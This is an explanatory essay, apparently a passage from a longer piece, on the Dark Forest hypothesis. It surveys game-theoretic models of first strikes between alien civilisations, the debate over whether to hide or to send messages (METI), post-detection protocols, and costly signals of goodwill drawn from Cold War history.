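Earth's atmosphere is better evidence. It has contained plenty of oxygen, a possible sign of life, for more than two billion years, which is long enough for a weapon to arrive from anywhere in the galaxy. Earth still has life, which suggests that nobody nearby destroys every living planet they find. But a civilisation afraid of rivals might ignore microbes and attack only when it detected technology. There is also a survivorship bias, because a destroyed civilisation could not make Jebari and Asker's argument.

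Other civilisations may also be hiding. A galaxy full of frightened civilisations could look as quiet as one full of peaceful ones, and a frightened neighbour that had found Earth might still attack. Distance would not restrain a nearby civilisation, so Jebari and Asker need a mechanism that works at short range, such as fear of witnesses. The best evidence for such a mechanism would be a neighbour that had survived 10,000 years of open broadcasting.

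Some people doubt that many civilisations are hiding. A comment in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilisations expand quickly and visibly and prevent others from developing. If even one civilisation in a thousand did this, a million civilisations would include a thousand that expand, and at least one of those would probably have reached Earth by now.

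Even so, Jebari and Asker's argument can be useful without being conclusive. In the earlier stag hunt, striking is better once the chance of attack exceeds one third. A civilisation that initially put that chance at one half would do better not to strike if the argument lowered its estimate to below one third.

### How much can an unseen party change?

Dam asked what a civilisation could conclude without assuming anything about how unseen civilisations would behave. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of first strikes, ten of which have a fixed set of known players.

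In Dam's model, civilisation A has located a neighbour, B, and wants to survive as long as possible. It can strike B at every opportunity, collaborate with it, or do neither. Each time step is long enough for a nearby civilisation to see what A does and for its response to reach A. A judges each option by the number of steps it expects to survive, counting a step if it is alive when the step begins. Unseen civilisations may attack A, strike B or help A, and what they do may depend on A's choice.

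In one of Dam's examples, B is a known aggressor that attacks A in every step after the first. A has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. B's attack destroys A 99 per cent of the time, and A's strike destroys B 90 per cent of the time. With two later steps, and nobody else involved, the calculation goes as follows:

- A is certain to be alive at the start of the first step and has a 0.9 chance of being alive at the start of the next, whatever it does.
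- If it does neither, B attacks, and A's chance of reaching the last step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.008. The total is 1.91 steps.
- If A strikes, B has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving to attack. A's chance of reaching the last step is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.99), or 0.73. The total is 2.63 steps.

Striking is therefore better by 0.72 steps. The worst case for striking is an unseen party that destroys B at once whatever A does, attacks A if A has struck, and protects A if A has done neither. If this party is almost certain to succeed each time, striking gives A about 1.9 steps and doing neither gives it 2.8, so striking is worse by 0.9. If A thinks the chance that such a party exists is *w*, striking is better on average as long as 0.72(1 − *w*) is more than 0.9*w*, so *w* must be below 0.445. No other unseen party could make striking compare worse, so below 0.445 striking is the better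 choice whatever else A believes about unseen civilisations.

Dam's general formula for the threshold is

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)),

where *m* is the advantage of the better course if no unseen party acts, *a* is the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and *n* is the number of later steps, which must be at least two. Dam proves that *m* is always smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), so the threshold is always below one half. This applies to collaborating and to doing neither as well as to striking, unless A knows that the alternative would destroy it.

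The next table gives the results for the known aggressor over longer periods.

| Later steps | Steps A expects if it strikes | Steps A expects if it does neither | Threshold | Threshold if unseen parties never help A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.91 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 1.91 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 9.20 | 1.91 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls to 0.039 because a powerful protector could keep A alive for all 200 steps, while destroying B can gain it only about seven extra steps. That gain is small because A has a ten per cent chance of dying in each step even if nobody attacks it. If the protector could raise A's chance of surviving each step only to 99 per cent, the threshold over 200 steps would be about 0.086.

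Distance raises the threshold, because a distant civilisation has less time to respond to what A does. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen civilisation is close enough for its reply to arrive before the fifth step. But A can never be sure that it hasn't missed a closer civilisation.

A probability above the threshold means only that some belief about the unseen parties would make another course better than striking. That belief may be far-fetched, so striking may still be the better choice. Few people would expect an unseen party to destroy B, then protect A if A had been peaceful and kill A if it had not.

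Korhonen and Yu have simpler witnesses in mind. Suppose, with the same figures over two later steps, that the only possible unseen party is a witness that is almost certain to destroy A if A strikes, and otherwise does nothing. If B is known to be an aggressor, striking is still better unless A thinks such a witness is more than about 99 per cent likely to exist, because B would almost certainly destroy A anyway. If B has only a ten per cent chance of being an aggressor, and striking would not provoke it, a nine per cent chance of a witness is enough to make doing neither better. Fear of witnesses is therefore a much better reason not to attack a neighbour that might be harmless than not to attack one that is certain to attack.

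### How a strike could make its author safer

Unseen parties do not always make a strike more dangerous. In another of Dam's examples, B is harmless, but two hostile civilisations that A has not seen are nearby. Each can attack only once. The strong one knows where A is, and its attack would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. The weak one has not found A, and its attack would have only a 10 per cent chance.

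If A does neither, the strong civilisation values an attack on A at 0.891, because A has a 90 per cent chance of still being there when the attack arrives. Attacking someone else is worth 0.847, so it attacks A. If A strikes B instead, the weak civilisation notices A and attacks it first. The strong civilisation must then allow for the chance that A will already be dead, which lowers the value of attacking A to 0.803, so it attacks someone else. Over seven steps, A expects to be alive for 4.87 steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does neither.

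Dam calls this displacement. The strike attracts a weaker enemy that makes A a less reliable target. It does not deter the strong civilisation, which has nothing to fear from A. The example works only if the strong civilisation's other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891, so it would be a poor reason to attack anyone. But it shows that a civilisation cannot assume revealing itself will always shorten its life.

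Dam writes that the results "recommend no course". The results do not estimate how likely unseen civilisations are to exist, or whether those civilisations would help or attack. Anyone who argues for striking first or for restraint based only on what is known about one neighbour has to assume that no other civilisation is likely to act.

### When everyone knows who the bystanders are

Games with known bystanders give more definite answers. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, studies players who can each neutralise potential raiders before they attack. The number of raids depends on the order in which the threatened players decide, and is lowest when the least attractive target decides first.

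For example, two raiders might threaten a rich town and a poor town. Each town can stop only one raider, and a single raider would choose the rich town. If the rich town decides first, stopping one raider will not save it, because the poor town would then be safe and have no reason to stop the other. So the rich town does nothing, the poor town stops one raider to save itself, and the other raids the rich town. If the poor town decides first, it stops one raider to save itself, the rich town stops the other, and there are no raids. With a third raider this would fail, because both towns would suffer a raid unless they stopped at least two. An undetected raider could therefore make a pre-emptive attack useless.

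In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) ask when a bystander will help the victim of an attack. An attacker threatens two countries but may want only one of them. For each country, surrendering is better than resisting alone but worse than resisting together. The bystander sees the attack on its neighbour and has to estimate the chance that it will be next.

In one version of the model, the bystander helps the victim if the chance that the attacker also wants the bystander's country is above 60 per cent. The attacker values each country at between 0 and 1, and only the attacker knows the values. If the attacker's losses from an attack would be 0.2, an attacker that wants the first country has a 67 per cent chance of wanting the second too. The bystander would help, so nobody attacks. If the losses would be 0.3, the chance falls to 54 per cent. The bystander may then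 stay out, the victim surrenders, and the chance of an attack can rise from zero to 91 per cent. Higher expected losses can thus make an attack more likely, because bystanders think that only an attacker with a special grievance would accept them.

A problem for Korhonen's argument about witnesses is that a witness to a resource-intensive interstellar attack might conclude that the attacker had a particular quarrel with its victim. The witness would then have less reason to risk punishing the attacker.

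Treaties can make bystanders more or less willing to help. Suppose an attack brings a loss of 0.2, the bystander would lose 1 if conquered, and it signs a neutrality treaty with the attacker that either would lose 0.1 by breaking. The chance that the bystander is next falls to 51 per cent, but that chance must now exceed 70 per cent to justify helping, so the bystander stays out. The chance of an attack on its neighbour rises from zero to 96 per cent, and the chance that the attacker later turns on the bystander rises from zero to 49 per cent. Che and colleagues compare this to the German–Soviet pact of 1939, signed two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The pact made it easier for Soviet leaders to see Germany's attack on Poland as a limited war.

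A collective-defence treaty has the opposite effect, because it penalises a country that refuses to help. But it can leave outsiders exposed, because a member that expects its allies to protect it later has less reason to defend a non-member neighbour now. Che and colleagues suggest that when Russia attacked Ukraine, a non-member, it may have expected NATO members to have less reason to defend it, though they do not claim that the alliance caused the invasion.

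### What could Cold War allies and neutrals do?

NATO members announced that they would treat an attack on one as an attack on all. This was never a complete guarantee, and *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) considers when an ally might be justified in breaking its duty to defend another. But Soviet planners could read the treaty and count the American troops in West Germany. An unseen civilisation has promised nothing and could not make a promise without revealing itself.

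On Earth, a state considering an attack could also ask bystanders how they would react. In August 1969, after the border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The following month, a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. The Soviet Union did not attack, though it had other reasons not to. A civilisation in space might wait centuries for an answer, and it could not ask a bystander it had not found.

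Sweden is a closer comparison because its intentions were partly hidden. It was officially neutral but secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war, so Soviet leaders could not rely on it to stay out. But they knew where it was and roughly how strong its forces were.

Being visible could also endanger bystanders. The first American plan for all-out nuclear war that combined the forces of all the services took effect in 1961. Under it, the United States would have struck China along with the Soviet Union, even if China had stayed out of the war. An attacker in space could also strike bystanders, but only those it had found. An unseen witness may therefore be a better deterrent than a visible one of the same strength, as long as the attacker suspects it is there.

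## Is it safer to hide, to send messages or to prove goodwill?

An undiscovered civilisation can stay quiet, announce itself, or do something to show that it is peaceful. Each choice affects how likely a neighbour is to find it and what that neighbour will then believe about it.

### When hiding pays

Broadcasting makes detection more likely, and detection makes destruction more likely. Let *d* be the amount that broadcasting adds to the chance of detection, *h* the amount that detection adds to the risk of destruction, and *M* the loss from extinction. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou shows that hiding is better when

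*d* × *h* × *M* > *B* + *C*,

where *B* is the gain from contact and *C* is the cost of hiding.

Suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of detection from 1 to 3 per cent, an increase (*d*) of 0.02. Suppose also that 10 per cent of civilisations are hostile, that their strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and that peaceful civilisations never strike. The risk of destruction after detection is then 7 per cent. If the risk without detection is 0.1 per cent, detection adds 0.069 (*h*). Broadcasting therefore raises the overall risk of destruction by *d* times *h*, or 0.00138. Hiding is better if destruction would be more than about 725 times as bad as losing the gains from contact and using resources to hide.

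The case for hiding is much easier to make than the case for striking first. It assumes that some civilisations are hostile, but not that strikes usually succeed or that peaceful civilisations panic. In Ou's first simulation, the share of civilisations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less in every run. When Ou removed the hostile civilisations and made contact valuable enough, most civilisations kept broadcasting.

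The argument is almost too strong, because if *M* can be as large as we like, silence is better however small *d* and *h* are. But contact might also save a civilisation, for example by teaching it how to avoid a disaster. In the example, if detection lowered a civilisation's other risks of extinction by more than 6.9 percentage points on average, broadcasting would be better however large *M* was. We have no evidence that contact would bring such a benefit or that ten per cent of civilisations are hostile.

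### Can a planet hide?

Smith doubts that a civilisation could hide from a powerful neighbour. Space is mostly transparent, and anyone able to attack across light years could probably build very large telescopes or send out probes. Astronomers on Earth already discuss using the Sun's gravity as a lens to see mountains and oceans on planets around other stars. Smith argues that if the most powerful civilisations wanted to kill everyone else, they would check every star without waiting for a message.

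Earth's oxygen-rich air may already have revealed that the planet has life. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) notes that observers around some stars would see Earth pass in front of the Sun once a year, and could probably find evidence of life in its air. Only about one star in 200 lies in the right direction to see this, but observers elsewhere could study the light Earth reflects if they had better telescopes.

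Observers could learn more from industrial gases. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, pollutants and artificial greenhouse gases are easier to detect on a distant planet than city lights or satellites. Even cleaning up pollution could reveal a civilisation. If the level of an industrial gas rose and then fell fairly quickly, as might happen with the CFCs that damage Earth's ozone layer, an observer could infer that someone had started to regulate it.

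Factories began making CFCs in about 1930, so light carrying this evidence has travelled less than 100 light years. A civilisation within that distance may already know about human technology if its telescopes are good enough, in which case radio silence would do almost nothing to prevent detection. Silence could still help humanity hide from civilisations that are farther away or have weaker telescopes. In the earlier example, if broadcasting raised the chance of detection by only one percentage point, extinction would have to be more than about 1,450 times as bad as the loss from staying silent for hiding to be the better choice.

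Smith also asks who would do the killing if every civilisation were hiding and so avoided building powerful spaceships or other large machines. This is a good objection to the idea that all the attackers are hidden, but it is less convincing if a single crude probe can devastate a planet, because a civilisation might launch one without building anything its neighbours could see.

The lack of detected signals does not show that anyone is hiding. Ou points out that astronomers would also hear nothing if civilisations soon died out, or if advanced ones were deliberately leaving Earth alone. Astronomers may also have searched too little. According to Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020), if the galaxy contained 10,000 technological species, astronomers would have to search 10 to 20 million stars on average to find one. Breakthrough Listen, the largest search, aims to cover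 a million, so it would have at least a 90 per cent chance of finding none even if all 10,000 were broadcasting detectable signals. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a dark forest, and otherwise expected 10,000 broadcasters, should therefore raise that chance to no more than 11 per cent if a search of a million stars found nothing.

### The dispute over messages

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or METI, means deliberately sending signals to possible civilisations. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who sent several such messages, pointed out that if every civilisation only listens, nobody will ever hear anything. Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, adds that older civilisations may be waiting for newcomers to show interest. In 2017 his organisation helped send a message to a star about 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive in the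 early 2040s.

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might turn out for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. In 2015 Brin, Elon Musk and others signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Some opponents would allow carefully worded messages, and others consider any transmission unethical.

Vakoch debated the question with the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*. Vakoch said that it was "too late" to hide, because any civilisation a couple of centuries ahead of humanity would already know about Earth from its radio and television signals. He added that Columbus came without an invitation from Native Americans. Mounk replied that a directed message could reach civilisations that were farther away or less advanced. Vakoch agreed that this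 was true for a star 1,000 light years away, but said such stars were of little interest because a reply would take 2,000 years.

Mounk's argument is the stronger one. Earth's broadcasts have travelled only about a hundred light years, and *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024), a proposal for a new message, concedes that the early ones may be too weak to detect. A message aimed at a nearby star also continues past it to whatever lies beyond.

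Vakoch and Mounk also disagreed about how much humanity has to lose. Vakoch blamed much of the fear on biases, such as assuming that action is riskier than inaction and giving too much weight to vivid scenes from films. Mounk compared messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) to eating an unknown berry in a forest, which makes sense for someone who is starving but not for someone with enough food. Vakoch answered that many people do not feel so secure, and that "Please help" was one of the strongest themes when he asked people around the world what they would say to another civilisation.

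If humanity is in serious danger from itself, advice from a civilisation that has lasted for millions of years could be worth a considerable risk. But advice from 50 light years away would arrive at least a century after we asked for it, so METI is a poor remedy for near-term dangers.

### De Vladar's game

In *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, De Vladar (2012) asked how often humanity should transmit. In his model, each civilisation either only listens or also broadcasts. The table gives humanity's payoffs.

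| | The other side only listens | The other side also broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity only listens** | 0 | 1 + *c* |
| **Humanity broadcasts to a communicative civilisation** | −*c* | ρ |
| **Humanity broadcasts to a belligerent civilisation** | −*c* − *e* | ρ |

Here *c* is the cost of broadcasting, *e* is the loss if a belligerent civilisation exploits humanity, and ρ is the reward when both sides broadcast. De Vladar assumes that a belligerent civilisation does no harm if both have broadcast, because each is then wary and reveals little, as in the Cold War.

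Humanity does not know how many civilisations are belligerent or how many are broadcasting, so de Vladar treats every possibility as equally likely. He concludes that it should transmit to a share of stars equal to about

2(*c* + 1)/*e*,

as long as ρ is less than a sixth of *e*. If the reward is larger than that, it should never transmit. In his example, *c* + 1 is worth between 100 million and one billion euros, and *e* is about 10 trillion, ten times one estimate of the cost of the Iraq war. Humanity should then send messages to between 10 and 100 of every million stars that it scans.

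De Vladar acknowledges that it is counterintuitive for a larger reward to lead to fewer messages. This happens because he sets the share of stars to broadcast to so that the average payoff is the same whether or not conditions favour broadcasting, which is a way of hedging. A civilisation that wanted the highest average payoff would either always broadcast or never do so, because in this model the average changes in a straight line with that share.

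The answer also depends on the cost assigned to disaster. Ten trillion euros is only about a tenth of what the world produces in a year. If extinction were counted as a thousand times worse than that, the recommended share would fall below one star in a million. De Vladar compares messaging many stars to holding a portfolio of investments, but a civilisation destroyed because of one message could not make up the loss with gains from the others.

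### Could a message look like bait?

Korhonen considers METI fairly safe, partly because he imagines decoys set to trap aggressors, and a hostile listener might mistake a message from an apparently weak civilisation for one of them. He adds that a civilisation too strong to fear retaliation could probably find Earth without a message.

This leaves out the civilisation Mounk worries about, which could destroy Earth safely but has not yet noticed Earth. A listener could also test the decoy theory, because Earth's long record of oxygen and recent rise in industrial gases would be hard to fake. But the listener could not use a telescope to rule out a stronger civilisation secretly guarding a real young one.

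The sender cannot control how a listener interprets its message. *Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index* (2025) lists curiosity, naivety, a call for help and a mistaken belief in one's own superiority as likely interpretations of an unprompted message from Earth. A hostile listener who interpreted the message in any of these ways might see Earth as an easy target.

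### Who may transmit?

In 2022, Wright and colleagues found no significant restrictions on METI, and the main guidelines still do not cover it. The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental organisation, adopted its first principles for handling a detection in 1989. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), a task group began the latest revision in 2022. The IAA published it in June 2026.

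Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), astronomers who confirm a detection should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until there have been international consultations, through the United Nations and similar bodies, on whether to answer and what to say. The press release *The International Academy of Astronautics Adopts Updated Declaration of Principles* (2026) states that this decision "belongs to all of humanity". A footnote to the declaration excludes messages sent before any detection.

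An astronomer who finds a civilisation should therefore wait for the United Nations before replying, while a group that has found nobody can transmit to any star. This gap matters because silence works only if everyone keeps it. If fifty groups had suitable transmitters, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of deciding that a message was safe, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one transmitted.

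### Proving goodwill at a price

A promise of peace is cheap talk, so a suspicious listener has little reason to believe it. A costly signal is an act that shows good intentions because a hostile party would not find it worthwhile. Ou's exact condition is that a peaceful sender must lose no more from the act than it would gain from being trusted, and a hostile sender must lose at least as much as it would gain.

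Suppose a peaceful sender and a hostile one would each gain 10 from being trusted. If the peaceful sender would lose 6 by performing an act and the hostile one would lose 15, only the peaceful sender performs it, and anyone who sees it can trust the sender. If both would lose 6, both perform it, so it doesn't show which kind the sender is. If both would lose 12, neither performs it.

A government can signal goodwill better by giving up something that mainly an aggressor needs than by simply spending a lot of money. Expense alone is not enough, since burning a billion dollars costs a hostile government as much as a peaceful one. The hostile government may even value its rival's trust more, because it plans to exploit that trust.

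In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also remove assault troops and river-crossing equipment, which an army needs much more to invade West Germany than to defend East Germany.

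Suppose a NATO analyst thought beforehand that Soviet leaders were equally likely to be aggressive or frightened. If 80 per cent of frightened leaders and 10 per cent of aggressive ones would have made such cuts, the analyst should lower the estimated chance that they were aggressive from 50 to 11 per cent.

Some American officials remained unconvinced. The cuts saved money the Soviet Union badly needed and left it with nuclear weapons and millions of troops. In January 1989 the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over. Soviet leaders gave stronger evidence of goodwill later that year, when they let Communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. An expansionist government would have found losing those allies much harder to accept than a smaller army.

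### What could serve between the stars?

Ou suggests that a civilisation might disarm irreversibly, give away resources or disclose technology. Disarmament would be hard to verify without inspection. An observer 50 light years away might see a giant laser go dark but could not tell whether its owner had another.

Sharing some kinds of knowledge might be a better way to prove goodwill. For example, a civilisation could send its neighbour instructions for detecting and deflecting fast projectiles. A peaceful sender would lose little by doing so, but a hostile one would make its own attack harder. The neighbour could test the instructions before relying on them, though it would have to make sure that the machines they described did nothing harmful.

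Broadcasting could itself be a costly signal of peaceful intent, because a hunter that depended on concealment would lose its main protection. But a civilisation using a decoy wants to be noticed, and one too strong to fear anyone loses nothing by revealing itself. This is a problem for Korhonen's defence of METI, because the more likely a message is to be bait, the less it shows that its sender is peaceful.

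Costly signals can also make silence look suspicious. In Ou's model, if every peaceful civilisation sends one, a neighbour that sends none must be hostile. A civilisation that hid out of fear would then be mistaken for a hostile one.

Korhonen thinks a physical visit may be the only way to check what another civilisation says, but an approaching spacecraft would look like a weapon. He warns that a human probe could accidentally damage a civilisation in hiding, which might strike back to prevent further "attacks".

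A probe's builders could reduce this fear by slowing it down early. Slowing from a tenth of light speed to 30 kilometres a second would cut the kinetic energy of each tonne by a factor of a million, to the equivalent of about 107 tonnes of TNT. Braking would take a great deal of fuel or equipment that an attacker planning a high-speed collision would not need. But a probe that braked could still be a spy, and the target might fire before it saw the probe slow down.

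NATO officers could judge Gorbachev's concessions because they knew how useful a tank division was to an invader. Alien observers without such knowledge would have to guess how much a sacrifice hurt the civilisation that made it, and could learn little from the act if they guessed wrong.

### Do the two sides need a common language?

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis frame their doubts about interstellar messages as a problem of radical translation, a term from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a local person says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "part of a rabbit" or "a brief stage in a rabbit's life". The linguist can try the word in other situations and see whether people agree, though Quine thought this would never settle every question about its meaning.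 Civilisations light years apart cannot test words this way, because they have no shared surroundings to refer to.

Supporters of METI reply that mathematics and physics provide a common starting point. *The Last Arecibo Message*, for example, expresses average human height as the number 14, to be multiplied by the wavelength of the signal. Anyone who receives the signal can measure its wavelength, about 12 centimetres, and work out a height of 1.7 metres. The signal itself gives both sides something to refer to. This works well for quantities that both sides can measure, but a promise can't be measured in this way.

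Even simple messages may be hard to understand. Wright and colleagues write that most people who have studied the 1974 Arecibo message now think it is too obscure even for other humans to understand. They add that scientists have not been able to translate dolphin communication, even though humans share ancestors with dolphins and can watch them closely.

*Place Your Bets* (2023) summarises a more hopeful argument by Steven J. Firth, that any civilisation humans met would have evolved in the same physical universe and needed cooperation to develop technology. Firth thinks this makes communication possible, and that both sides would recognise how much they could gain from it. In his view, the Hobbesian trap arises because each side concentrates on avoiding the worst outcome. His argument gives a reason to expect aliens to be capable of cooperation, but not to expect them to cooperate with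 strangers, since the Americans and Soviets aimed missiles at each other despite belonging to the same species and living under the same physical laws.

An action that an attacker would be unwilling to take may need less translation than a promise. Observers could see a probe slow down without understanding its builders' language, but to read this as goodwill they would have to work out why an attacker would not have done the same.

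### Human rivals

Preparing for hostile aliens could make people on Earth less safe. Oxnevad (2021) argues in *The Truth is Mostly Right Here* that an alien threat would give governments an excuse for almost unlimited weapons, because nobody knows what aliens could do. A government could tell its rivals that the weapons were not for use against them, while increasing its own security at their expense.

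Oxnevad gives the example of a 2021 American intelligence report on unexplained objects in the sky. The possible explanations included secret American projects, Russian or Chinese technology, and a category called "other". He suggests that a government could use the idea of aliens to disguise tests of its own advanced aircraft.

Oxnevad thinks defence against aliens would be a plausible enough excuse to offset other states' concerns. But such a defence seems more likely to alarm them, because a laser that could deflect an interstellar projectile could also destroy their satellites, and they could not check that its owner would use it only against aliens. Governments would be risking an arms race with each other to protect themselves from alien attackers that might not exist.

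Even a peaceful signal from space could set governments against each other. Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued in 2020 that states might fight to monopolise communication with an alien civilisation, and they wanted observatories to adopt security measures like those at nuclear power plants. Wright and colleagues replied that one state would be very unlikely to achieve a monopoly, and that such measures might cause the conflict they were meant to prevent. They recommend sharing the data openly. The IAA also wants astronomers to publish their evidence and to keep copies in at least two parts of the world.
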